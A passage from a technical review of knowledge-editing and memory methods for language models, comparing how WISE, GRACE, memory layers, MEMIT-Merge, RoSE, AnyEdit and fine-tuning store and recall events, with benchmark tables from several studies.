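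$$\max(0, \Delta(x_i) - \alpha) + \max(0, \beta - \Delta(x_e)) + \max\big(0, \gamma - (\Delta(x_e) - \Delta(x_i))\big)$$

It falls to zero once the unrelated input scores below $\alpha$, the edit scores above $\beta$, and the gap between them is at least $\gamma$.

WISE is also designed to keep edits from overwriting each other. It divides them into groups, called shards, and gives each shard its own copy of the side memory, in which it trains only a random fraction $\rho$ of the weights. With two shards and $\rho = 0.2$, 4% of the weights change in both copies. A procedure called Ties-Merge then combines the copies by dropping small changes, picking a direction (up or down) for each weight, and averaging the changes in that direction. Results were best when about 3% of the weights changed in every copy. Wang and colleagues suggest that a little overlap helps anchor the merged copies, while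 more overlap causes conflicts.

The merged version adds 0.64% to the model's parameters and about 3% to its running time. Another version, WISE-Retrieve, keeps several side memories and uses the one with the highest $\Delta$.

### Do reliability, generalization and locality conflict?

Wang and colleagues argue that earlier editors cannot achieve reliability, locality and generalization together over long sequences of edits, a problem they call the "impossible triangle". Editing the original weights damages earlier edits (reliability) and other knowledge (locality). Retrieving stored vectors, as GRACE does, protects both but fails on reworded prompts (generalization). The paper presents WISE as a way to achieve all three.

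Their results on ZsRE support this, but Ren and colleagues later got very different results when they let the model answer freely. The table compares 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B in the first test with about 1,300 edits to its chat version in the second. Each cell gives reliability, generalization and locality, in percent.

| Method | Wang and colleagues, customary scoring | Ren and colleagues, free answers |
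|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 36 / – / – | 2.5 / 2.3 / 11.5 |
| ROME | 1 / 1 / 0 | 0.6 / 0.5 / 0.0 |
| GRACE | 97 / 8 / 100 | 49.0 / 0.4 / 9.2 |
| WISE | 77 / 72 / 100 | 8.2 / 6.7 / 8.7 |
| SCR (retrieval of text) | – | 80.7 / 73.3 / 16.2 |

The two locality columns measure different things. The first compares the edited model's answers with the unedited model's. The unedited model scores 11.5% on the second, so a method can't score much higher there unless it improves the model's answers.

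GRACE shows the predicted pattern in both tests, with fair reliability and almost no generalization. WISE's advantage largely disappears in the second test. On Llama 3.1 8B, its reliability was about 3% even after a single edit, roughly the same as the unedited model's, so the accumulation of edits can't be the cause of the low score. It did better on Llama 2 13B, with 31% after one edit and 15% after the full sequence. WISE may need careful tuning for each model, but the later results give little reason to think it resolves the conflict in general.

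SCR does well on all three measures, so the conflict does not occur in every kind of retrieval. The batch-equivalent editors of Liu and colleagues also weaken the claim about original weights. These editors kept high reliability and generalization on ZsRE through 10,000 single edits, though under a more lenient scoring rule.

Even GRACE's 49% depends on how strictly testers judge an answer, since Yang and colleagues measured only 1.2% for single edits to the same chat model.

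### Memory layers with millions of slots

A memory layer replaces a feed-forward layer with a large table of slots, each holding a key and a value. Both are weights that training can adjust. For each token, the layer computes a query vector $q$, finds the set $I$ of the few slots whose keys match it best, and outputs a weighted average of their values:

$$y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i v_i, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(K_I\,q)$$

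The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The other slots play no part in processing that token.

Comparing the query with millions of keys would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) solved this by building each key from two halves. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys each give $1{,}024^2$ combinations, or about a million slots. Because a slot's score is the sum of its halves' scores, the layer compares the query with only 2,048 half-keys and then combines the best from each list.

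In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) used memory layers in language models with up to 8 billion ordinary weights. Adding a million memory slots, shared by three layers, raised the score of a model with 373 million weights on the question set TriviaQA from 17.7 to 28.1, compared with 24.9 for an ordinary model with 720 million weights. Replacing more than three layers made results worse, so the model still needed most of its ordinary layers.

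They then kept a model at 1.3 billion ordinary weights and enlarged its memory. Accuracy on factual questions rose steadily up to the largest size tested, 64 million slots. With that many slots, the model came close to a Llama model with 7 billion weights that had used twice as much training text and ten times the computation. The memory saved computation but not storage, because the slots alone contained 128 billion weights.

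Berges and colleagues pretrained these layers along with the rest of the model on up to a trillion tokens. Their results show that slots are a good place to store facts from the pretraining data, but not that anyone can add a new event to a finished model.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tested whether a model with a memory layer can learn new facts later. Their model had 1.3 billion weights and a million memory slots in one layer. Training every slot that the model read while processing the new text caused too much forgetting, because some of those slots serve general purposes such as grammar. They therefore trained only the values of slots that the model read unusually often while processing that text.

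For each batch of text, they count how often the model reads slot $i$, written $c(i)$. They also record $n_i$, the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary text that read the same slot. With $N$ background batches, the slot's score is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{N+1}{n_i+1}$$

This is TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a document. Suppose a slot accounts for 2% of the reads in a batch. Its score is zero if all 1,000 background batches also read it, and $0.02 \times \ln(100.1) \approx 0.09$ if only nine do. Training then changes the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

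Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, one after another, and measured forgetting on a separate set of factual questions, NaturalQuestions. The NaturalQuestions score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, although all three methods taught the model the new facts about equally well. These drops are relative to a low starting score, only about 0.14 out of 1 for an ordinary model of this kind.

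The methods also used different optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes, because Lin and colleagues chose the best one for each method. Sparse fine-tuning still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same optimizer, so the choice of optimizer doesn't explain the whole difference.

Each fact came as a full batch of 64 paraphrases, so the experiment did not test learning from one exposure. The background sample also stayed fixed throughout, so a slot that holds last week's event is protected only if ordinary text happens to use it too. Similarly, ROME's matrix $C$ gives no specific protection to earlier edits.

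Later work on a smaller model found a less favourable balance. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct after pretraining and trained the model on medical exam questions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | Medical exam (%) | Perplexity | TriviaQA (%) |
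|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Sparse memory, added beside the original layers | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Sparse memory, replacing the original layers | 35.4 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

The added memory caused almost no forgetting, but it learned only about half as much as the other methods, which may partly explain the low forgetting. The sparse rows also include an initial round of training on general text, which could account for the slight improvement in perplexity.

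In the earlier *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, the same four researchers (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) replaced layers in this model and retrained the new ones on general text. With sparse updates, the model quickly learned to answer factual questions, while full fine-tuning made it worse at school mathematics. But the original layers seem worth keeping, given how much the replacement version lost in the later comparison.

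### When a question doesn't match the stored memory

A side memory can fail in two ways even if its contents are perfect. The router may miss a question about a stored event, and the model then answers as if the event had never been written. Or the router may send an unrelated question to the memory, and the model gives a wrong answer. Loosening the match reduces the first error and increases the second. WISE sets its threshold to the lowest score of any edit, so the threshold can only fall as edits accumulate, and a single edit with a weak score loosens the match for all the others.

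In Wang and colleagues' own test, the router separated edits and their rewordings from unrelated questions almost perfectly. But the edits came from ZsRE and the unrelated questions from NaturalQuestions, so the router may have partly learned to tell the two datasets apart. To work for events, it would have to distinguish questions about the sale in Oban from questions about what Ruth Calder did in June.

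Choosing among several memories is harder. Wang and colleagues compared WISE-Retrieve with an ideal version that always picks the right side memory. After 2,000 edits, reliability was 68% with the real router and 77% with the ideal one. After 3,000 edits, the figures were 61% and 75%. The 3,000-edit results imply that the router picked the right memory 81% of the time if misrouted questions scored zero, but only 64% of the time if they scored 36%, as the unedited model does. The questions had the same wording as the edits, so rewording can't explain the errors.

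Memory layers have no separate router, but they depend on a similar match. Training can help the model answer a question only if the model reads some of the changed slots when it processes that question. Lin and colleagues typically found 100 to 500 slots that were read for both the question and every paraphrase of a fact. For the fact that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* was called Vienna, there were 169 such slots, and training 25 slots was enough for a correct answer.

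Those questions and paraphrases mostly named the same people and things. Someone who asks what happened at the Oban ferry terminal on 9 May 2023 mentions neither Ruth Calder nor a boat. The question could still reach slots linked to the place and date, but other events in Oban would have changed some of them.

Broad cues cause a different problem for GRACE and WISE-Retrieve, because GRACE selects only one entry and WISE-Retrieve only one side memory. If a user asks who has taken part in events at the terminal, GRACE can return at most one stored value, however many events it holds. A question about 10 May, when nothing happened, may also be close enough to the stored question about 9 May to wrongly trigger the 9 May answer.

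Ren and colleagues tested WISE and GRACE on a dataset of events. On Llama 3.1 8B, after the full sequence of edits, WISE answered 6.0% of questions about the events correctly and GRACE 6.4%, both slightly below the unedited model's 7.1%. SCR reached 53.0%. Neither side memory helped the model recall events, though the test doesn't separate routing errors from other failures.

Text retrieval also depends on matching the question to a stored report. As a store grows, an old report can rank so low in the search results that the model never receives it, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls functional forgetting. But a search program can compare the question with the full report, including its date and place, and return several reports at once.

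### Inspecting and deleting a memory

Someone who runs such a system may need to find out what it has stored about Davit Lomidze, or remove it at his request. How easy this is depends mostly on whether each event has its own record.

| Design | Form of the memory | Inspecting it | Deleting one event | Deleting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Stored vectors | List the entries and test which questions match | Remove its entries | Detach the codebook |
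| WISE | Copied weight matrix | Ask the model questions | No direct way | Discard the side memory |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Values in slots | Log which slots a question reads | Restore the old values, which also undoes later writes to those slots | Restore a saved copy of the table |
| Text retrieval | Text | Read it | Delete the record | Delete the database |

GRACE is the closest of these methods to storing memories as text, although nobody can read its entries directly because they are vectors. Deleting an entry also doesn't perfectly reverse an edit, because an entry with a widened radius may serve several edits, and a neighbouring key whose radius shrank to make room keeps its smaller radius.

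With WISE, by contrast, users can discard a harmful side memory without touching the main model, as Wang and colleagues point out. But merging mixes the changes for all the events in that memory. A separate LoRA adapter for each user, trained by distillation, would also be easy to discard as a whole but hard to edit event by event.

Even deleting text can leave traces. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, that a deleted record may survive in other stores derived from it. If an assistant has already summarized Davit Lomidze's week in Oban, deleting the original report does not remove the boat sale from the summary.

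## Why an event is harder to write than a fact

Locate-then-edit methods store a fact under the name of its subject, so all the events in one person's life share the same key. But people also ask about an event by its date, its place or another participant. A new event should also add to the record without replacing earlier ones. Editing methods have done poorly in the few direct tests. On a set of invented news events, the best weight-editing method answered about 14% of the questions correctly after a sequence of edits, while retrieval answered about 53% correctly.

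### Two events under one key

Suppose an editor writes two events into a model: "Ruth Calder sold Davit Lomidze a boat in Oban on 9 May 2023" and "Ruth Calder bought a bicycle in Leith on 2 June 2023". Both events get the same key, the one for "Ruth Calder", because the key can't reflect words after the name. The editor computes a separate target value for each event, but a weight matrix can map one key to only one value.

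The earlier two-dimensional example shows what happens. There the key was $(1,1)$, and the unedited layer turned it into $(1,1)$. Let the target be $(1,3)$ for the boat sale and $(1,7)$ for the bicycle, so that the residuals are $r_1 = (0,2)$ and $r_2 = (0,6)$. MEMIT's batch formula changes the output for the shared key by

$$\Delta k = \frac{2s}{1+2s}\cdot\frac{r_1+r_2}{2}, \qquad s = k^TC_0^{-1}k$$

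The second factor is the average of the two residuals. The first factor approaches 1 as the new facts get more weight relative to the old ones. With the old keys from that example, the output is $(1, 3.86)$ at equal weights and $(1, 4.85)$ when the new facts have ten times the weight. In the limit it is $(1,5)$, the average of the two targets, and the model may not be able to recover either event from that average. With $n$ events under one name, the output approaches the average of all $n$ targets.

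Writing the events one after another fails differently. ROME requires an exact fit, so the first edit makes the output $(1,3)$ and the second changes it to $(1,7)$, which leaves only the bicycle. An editor that reproduces the batch result at every step avoids this overwriting, but its output is again the average.

### When the date comes before the name

The key depends on the words before the name, so if the editor writes "On 9 May 2023 at the Oban ferry terminal, Ruth Calder sold a boat", the vector at "Calder" can reflect the date and the place.

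*MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) measured how far the words before a person's name move the keys apart in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For many facts about one person phrased like "John Smith's father is Bob", where nothing precedes the name, the average distance between keys was zero. Putting the relation first, as in "The name of the father of John Smith is Bob", raised it to 10.5. Facts about different people were about 26 apart in either form, so the preceding words separated the keys about 40% as much as a change of name did. MEMIT's edits succeeded more often when the keys were further apart.

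This separation makes recall harder, because the key at recall has to match the key at writing. The question "Where was Ruth Calder on 9 May 2023?" puts the date after the name, so the key at "Calder" contains nothing about the date. ROME averages the key over random prefixes, which helps with rewordings but removes the information that would distinguish two events.

An editor could instead use the date or the place as the subject, but other events share those too. A longer subject, such as "Ruth Calder's boat sale in Oban", would give the event its own key, but a question would then need to contain much the same phrase to retrieve the event.

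### Merging the facts about one subject

Dong and colleagues tested shared keys directly. They collected 100 facts with 100 different relations, such as father or doctoral advisor, and made John Smith the subject of all of them. In a second version, each fact had a different person as its subject. MEMIT's success rate on the John Smith facts dropped sharply with only two facts in a batch and was below 50% with ten. On the version with different names, it stayed close to 100% even with 100 facts.

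Their remedy, MEMIT-Merge, computes one target value for all the facts about a subject:

$$v = \arg\min_v \sum_j -\log P_v\left[o_j \mid s, r_j\right]$$

Here $s$ is the subject, and $r_j$ and $o_j$ are the relation and object of the $j$-th fact. A single value can serve several facts because the later layers use the rest of the question to pick out the relevant property. The original model already stores many facts about the Space Needle this way, under one key.

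Dong and colleagues report that MEMIT-Merge stays above 90% at batch sizes where MEMIT falls to about 50%. MEMIT-Merge does less well with all 100 facts in one batch.

| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 30 | 55 | 36 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 | 32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99 | 38 | 71 | 44 |
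| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 31 | 67 | 43 |

Constrained fine-tuning, which doesn't use subject keys, scored about the same on both versions (67% and 73% on Llama 3 8B). This supports the explanation that MEMIT fails because of shared keys. However, fine-tuning did far more damage to unrelated answers on that model.

The John Smith facts are still easier to write than events in one respect, because each has its own relation. If Ruth Calder sells a boat in May and a car in July, the two events share a subject and a relation. The merged value would have to hold both sales, and later layers would have to select between them by date.

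Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that the success of merged edits also depends heavily on how the prompt is phrased. They edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with MEMIT-Merge and tested it on S2RKE, which has several facts per subject. The edited model got 99.2% of the facts right when the prompt was a statement to complete, as in the edit, but only 75.5% when it was an instruction to answer a question.

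They explain the drop by comparing two lengths. The first is how much random noise they can add to the target value before the model stops giving the right answer reliably. This tolerance averaged 92.9 for a single fact but only 23.3 for a value that had to serve several facts. The second is how far the layer's output moves when the same question is worded differently, which averaged 26.1. This shift was therefore smaller than the tolerance for a single fact but larger than the tolerance for a shared value. The same was true on Llama 3.1 8B, where the tolerance fell from 10.2 to 1.7 and the shift was 2.6.

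Liu, Si and colleagues say that recall should fail when the shift is larger than the tolerance. Comparing the two is only suggestive, because a systematic shift may do more or less harm than random noise of the same length. After editing with MEMIT-Merge, the model still answered three quarters of the questions even though the average shift exceeded the average tolerance.

The large tolerance for single facts also casts doubt on tests that write one fact per subject. Liu, Si and colleagues suggest that a model edited this way tends to produce the new answer whenever the subject comes up. Such an edit looks robust to rewording, but that is no use when a person has taken part in twenty events.

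The paper's own editor, RoSE, makes two changes to MEMIT-Merge. It computes the merged value from eight wordings of each fact, which widens the tolerance for shifts in the output. It also replaces the matrix $C$, which describes how the old keys use each direction, with the identity matrix. In the standard formula, $C^{-1}$ amplifies small differences between keys in rarely used directions, so a slight rewording can shift the output a lot. On Llama 3.1 8B, the second change alone reduced the shift only to 2.2, still above the tolerance of 1.7, so RoSE needs both.

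Removing $C$ also removes the explicit protection for old knowledge. Liu, Si and colleagues argue that this is safe because the keys of different subjects are almost at right angles. Their average cosine similarity is 0.04 on Qwen2.5-7B, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Locality on S2RKE hardly changed. But the keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a similarity of about 0.5, and an edit stating that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16 also changed the answer for the iPhone 11. The same error occurred with MEMIT-Merge, which keeps $C$.

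With instruction-style questions, RoSE raised reliability on S2RKE to about 87% on both models. The researchers also built a test closer to personal events, LoCoMo-Edit, from seven long conversations between fictional characters. It has 893 questions, 207 of them about time. They wrote five to ten statements about a character into the model at once and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlapped with the correct answer.

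| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, all questions | Qwen2.5-7B, time | Llama 3.1 8B, all questions | Llama 3.1 8B, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 11.3 | 5.1 | 9.4 | 1.6 |
| MEMIT | 13.8 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 8.8 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 15.9 | 11.2 | 14.4 | 4.0 |
| RoSE | 21.9 | 19.1 | 24.5 | 14.7 |

RoSE roughly doubled the unedited score, but the result is still low for so few statements. RoSE also needs all the facts about a person at once. If Ruth Calder's events arrive over several months, the editor has to keep every earlier event and recompute her value each time a new one arrives. The editor would then be maintaining an external record of her events, which a retrieval system could simply search.

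### Questions that depend on several events

An editor that solved the problem of shared keys would still write each event in only one direction. To make the boat sale reachable from each participant, the place and the date, it would need at least four edits, with Ruth Calder, Davit Lomidze, the ferry terminal and 9 May 2023 as subjects. Each of these edits would share its key with other events. To answer a question that gives both the place and the date, the model would then have to find the one event they have in common, which the editing objectives do not train it to do.

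The standard editing objective is a poor fit for questions with several correct answers, because it raises the probability of only one. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so making "Lomidze" a more likely answer to "Who has been at the Oban ferry terminal?" makes the other visitors less likely answers. A correct edit would add Lomidze to the list of visitors.

Events are also harder to write because reports of them can arrive late. Suppose a model has already been edited to say that Ruth Calder was in Leith in June, and an edit in July adds that she was in Glasgow in April. If the newest edit overwrites earlier ones, the model will answer that she was last seen in Glasgow. Getting the right answer requires comparing the dates of all her events.

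The hardest case may be an event that never happened, because an edit about 9 May can easily change the model's answer about 10 May, even if nothing happened that day. An editor could write "no known event" for every empty combination of date and place, but daily dates over ten years and 1,000 places make 3.65 million combinations.

### How an edit erases the past

Knowledge editing usually treats the old answer as an error to remove. Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *History Matters* that an outdated answer is still true of the past. After they used MEMIT to change the president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden in GPT-J, the model named Barack Obama, not Trump, as the former president.

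The ATOKE benchmark is built from 8,820 chains of dated facts, such as the successive holders of an office. After each edit, it tests the model on the current fact and the fact it replaced. Some questions give dates ("from 2009 to 2017"), and others use relative terms such as "the previous term". In the key-value picture, both kinds of question can have the same key as the edit, because the dates often come after the subject's name.

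Yin and colleagues also proposed a partial fix, METO. It first queries the model for the fact it currently stores, then writes in both the old fact and the new one with their dates. It also makes separate edits with the dates as the target, so that the model completes "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" with "2017 to 2021". The table gives the percentage of correct answers after one update per chain.

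| Editor | Current fact, with dates | Past fact, with dates | Past fact, relative terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 80.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| MEND with METO | 83.3 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| ROME with METO | 100.0 | 20.3 | 16.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| MEMIT with METO | 86.4 | 30.3 | 24.3 |

After several updates to the same chain, the three editors answered only about 0.3% of dated questions about the past, compared with 16% to 22% with METO.

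Erasure may not fully explain the low scores, because GPT-J may have been bad at dated questions before any edit. The comparison has no figures for the unedited model, but constrained fine-tuning scored 0.06% on the dated past questions although it had taught the model only 6% of the new facts. The gains from METO still show how much of a two-item history an editor can write when that is the goal. ROME gained the least, and Yin and colleagues suggest that METO suits editors that can write several facts at once. This fits the shared-key example, where writing one fact at a time keeps only the last. MEMIT kept more of the past but lost 13 points on the current fact.

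For events, the remedy has to do more than keep the previous answer. Ruth Calder's purchase in Leith doesn't make her sale in Oban outdated, so there is nothing to replace. The events do change the present state, such as who owns the boat.

### ELKEN: an event and its consequences

*Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ELKEN, a benchmark that tests for those consequences. In its main example, the edit is a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi leaving Inter Miami for Inter Milan. The edited model should then answer that Messi plays for Inter Milan, in the Italian league Serie A. It should also answer that Inter Miami's captain is unknown, because Messi held that position and the sentence names no successor. Finally, it should predict that Inter Milan's ticket revenue will rise, which is a "tendency" in the benchmark's terms.

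To build the factual part, Peng and colleagues chose 16 types of event and wrote a template for each, such as "[Player A] transferred to [Club B]". Three annotators went through 81 Wikidata relations and marked which facts about the people and organizations involved would change. The researchers filled the templates with well-known names, and GPT-3.5 reworded the results. For the tendencies, GPT-3.5 invented more events and wrote most of the material. People checked the whole test set.

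The benchmark has 1,515 events, of which 841 come with factual questions. It includes 6,449 questions about facts and 10,150 about tendencies, and both totals include unrelated questions that test locality.

Peng and colleagues did not test ROME or MEMIT, which they considered suitable only for triples. The only method they tested that changed the model's own weights was fine-tuning on the event sentences. They compared it with retrieval and with placing the correct event directly in the prompt. The table shows the percentages for the factual questions. Its last column counts an event only if the model answered every factual question about it correctly.

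| Model | Fine-tuned | Retrieval | Correct event in prompt | Whole event right, correct event in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2.3 | 46.7 | 49.9 | 17.1 |
| TULU 2 | 4.7 | 59.3 | 63.8 | 30.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.1 | 60.4 | 64.5 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 68.7 | 73.5 | 39.0 |

Fine-tuning on the sentences taught the models almost none of the consequences. But even with the event in its prompt, GPT-4 inferred all the tested consequences for only 39% of events.

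Much of the difficulty came from questions whose right answer was "unknown" and questions that needed background knowledge. GPT-4 scored 63.6% when the answer was "unknown" and 79.9% when it was a specific name, while GPT-J scored 28.2% and 63.9%. When asked directly for the background facts, such as which league Inter Milan plays in, GPT-4 could recall 95.7% of them, but it got only 62.0% of the questions that needed them right. Some of the failures on events are therefore failures of inference, which better storage alone would not fix.

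### Retesting ELKEN with weight editors

Ren and colleagues later ran the missing comparison on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a Llama 8B model trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They dropped the tendency questions because things other than the edited event can affect the answers.

The weight editors couldn't take a whole event as input, so GPT-4o first converted each one into triples, while retrieval methods received the full text. The conversion can lose information. In an example from GPT-4o's instructions, Paul Wight founded NexGen Technologies in Bergen and appointed Martin Allen as chief executive. The two resulting triples name the company and its chief executive but leave out Bergen, so no editor could have written the location into the model.

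The table shows the percentage of questions about the events that were answered correctly. The first figure in each cell is for a model edited with one event, and the second is for a model edited with the whole sequence. RECT is a variant of ROME that limits the size of the weight change, and AdaLoRA is a form of LoRA adapter. AlphaEdit did not work on Llama 2.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B |
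|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 5.9 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| ROME | 2.4 / 0.0 | 17.4 / 0.0 | 12.9 / 0.3 |
| RECT | 7.7 / 0.0 | 18.5 / 0.0 | 14.7 / 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | – | 14.6 / 14.2 | 14.3 / 12.2 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 2.3 / 3.5 | 4.8 / 0.0 | 5.5 / 0.0 |
| AdaLoRA | 2.1 / 0.0 | 10.2 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 5.3 |
| WISE | 2.5 / 2.2 | 4.7 / 6.0 | 8.8 / 2.7 |
| GRACE | 2.3 / 2.3 | 6.4 / 6.4 | 9.2 / 9.0 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 41.9 / 44.3 | 43.6 / 53.0 | 51.5 / 53.0 |

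ROME and RECT did slightly better than AlphaEdit on a single event in Llama 3.1 but had collapsed by the end of the sequence. AlphaEdit already failed more than 85% of the questions after one event, and its score barely fell over the rest of the sequence, so the accumulation of edits doesn't explain its low score.

The damage to other answers did accumulate. Unedited Llama 3.1 got 56.7% of the unrelated questions right. With AlphaEdit, accuracy fell to 40.6% after one event and 20.0% after the sequence, while with SCR it was still 50.9%.

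Ren and colleagues conclude that editors that can handle facts fail on events, but the evidence is less clear for AlphaEdit. They score the ELKEN questions as portability, and AlphaEdit's 14.2% is higher than its 8.6% portability on ZsRE's simple facts, so its weakness is not specific to events. Detail lost in the conversion to triples may have further lowered its ELKEN score.

These tests are small and leave out much of what makes events distinctive. ELKEN has 841 events with factual questions, so the retest can't have covered more than that, and LoCoMo-Edit writes at most ten statements at a time. ELKEN's events are invented and mostly involve famous names that a model already knows a lot about. Its questions are about an event's consequences, and its template for a transfer has no slot for a date or a place. Neither test systematically varies the cue, requires a complete list of matching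 events, or checks whether the model invents an event for a date that has none. Huet and colleagues built their benchmark for such questions, but they tested models trained on event narratives, not models changed by knowledge editing.

### Editors for longer text

Some newer editors accept free text, so the event doesn't have to be converted to triples. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, observe that editors such as MEMIT change the hidden state at a single token and rely on it to steer the whole answer. That token's influence fades as the answer gets longer. They found that even leading editors struggle with texts of more than 100 tokens.

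AnyEdit splits the text into chunks $Y_1, \ldots, Y_K$ and handles them in order. For each chunk, it gives the model the question $X$ and all the earlier chunks, then changes the hidden state at the last token before the new chunk begins. It looks for the change that makes the new chunk most likely:

$$\delta_k = \arg\min_{\delta}\left(-\log P_{h_k+\delta}\left[Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \ldots, Y_{k-1}\right]\right)$$

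This produces one key and one target value per chunk, and a least-squares formula like MEMIT's writes them all into the weights together.

For events, the position of the keys may matter more than the length of the text. AnyEdit takes its first key at the end of the question rather than at the end of a name. If the question is "What happened at the Oban ferry terminal on 9 May 2023?", the key can reflect both the place and the date, so Ruth Calder's two events no longer need to share a key. But the key also reflects the wording of the question. A question that starts from Davit Lomidze would have a different key.

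Jiang and colleagues report an average improvement of 21.5% over strong earlier methods on three sets of longer texts. One set, EditEverything, includes news, mathematics and computer code, with entries of up to 458 tokens. They measured success by how similar the model's output was to the target text in wording and meaning. This measure suits an essay or a poem better than a record of events, because an account of the boat sale with the wrong date would score almost as high as a correct one.

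AnyEdit can split text into chunks of fixed length, which may cut a sentence in the middle. *AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) places the boundaries at the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, where $-\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is highest. Such tokens often mark the start of a new idea. The resulting chunks had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.59 for fixed-length chunks. Tian and colleagues report better results than AnyEdit on mathematics, code and narrative text.

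Their reason for wanting dissimilar chunks is a bound on crosstalk, the error that the other writes in a batch cause in chunk $j$:

$$\left\|\mathcal{E}^{(j)}\right\| \le \sum_{t \ne j} \|\delta_t\|\,\left|k_t^TAk_j\right|$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the change in value for chunk $t$, $k_t$ is its key, and $A$ is the inverse of the matrix that describes the old keys. Similar keys make the terms in the sum large.

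The same algebra applies to separate events in one batch. For simplicity, let $A$ be the identity matrix, and let all keys and changes have length 1. If twenty events have keys with a similarity of 0.04, like those of unrelated subjects, the bound for each event is $19 \times 0.04 = 0.76$. If the keys have a similarity of 0.9, the bound is 17.1, many times the size of the change the editor is trying to write. Splitting one report into well-chosen chunks does not help, because the high similarity is between different reports about the same people and places.

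## Training events into the weights

A developer can also write questions or documents about an event and train the model on them, instead of computing a weight change by formula. This training repeats each event many times in different wordings, so it takes a lot of time and compute. A model trained with a method called self-distillation correctly answered 59.9% of questions about a user's latest conversations, compared with 47.8% for a retrieval system. When the researchers repeated the questions 80 conversations later, the retrieval system answered more of them correctly.

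### Fine-tuning on a book of events

Huet and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning on their book of 196 synthetic events. They took every question that matched exactly one event and trained GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on these questions and their answers for 30 passes. In principle, the model could use this training to answer the other questions too, because it could combine the single events at a place to list everyone seen there.

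They scored answers by F1, which is high only if the model lists most of the right items and few wrong ones. If no event matches the cue, the model gets credit only if it names nothing. The table compares three ways of giving GPT-4o-mini the book.

| Events matching the cue | Fine-tuned | Retrieval | Whole book in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| One | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
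| Two | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Three to five | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Six or more | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The 0.83 is less impressive than it looks because the model was trained on those questions. The scores below it suggest that the model learned to answer every question with one event. A model that names exactly one of $n$ matching events has an F1 of $2/(n+1)$, which is 0.67 for two events and 0.40 for four. The fine-tuned model scored somewhat lower, as it would if it named one event but often the wrong one.

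Every training question had an answer, so the model was never trained to say that no event matched. It scored zero on all 150 questions without a matching event. For characters with at least two events, it gave the latest date, place or activity correctly 23% of the time, compared with 36% for retrieval. It never produced a complete list of a character's dates, places or activities.

These questions test full event recall, using many different cues. But the failures match gaps in the training questions, so it is unclear whether better training questions would work.

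### Self-distillation of a user's history

Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Remember*, used more varied questions and a different training objective. (The lead author is not the Fang of AlphaEdit.) They gave each user a LoRA adapter and updated it after every session, meaning one period of conversation with the assistant. The base model first writes down the main points of the session as dated sentences. It then turns each point into three kinds of training question. For the sale in Oban, they might look like this:

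| Kind | Question | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | In which town did Ruth Calder sell her boat? | Oban |
| Counterfactual | Who bought the boat that Ruth Calder sold in Leith? | She sold it in Oban, to Davit Lomidze |
| Unknown | How much did Davit Lomidze pay for the boat? | The conversations don't mention a price |

Training uses two versions of the same model. The teacher is the unchanged base model with the notes in its prompt: all those from the current session, plus as many recent sessions as fit into 12,000 characters. The student is the base model with the user's adapter and no notes. The student writes its own answer $y$ to a question $q$, and training moves its predictions at every token towards the teacher's:

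$$\text{loss}(q, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_T[\,\cdot \mid M, q, y_{<i}] \;\|\; P_S[\,\cdot \mid q, y_{<i}]\right)$$

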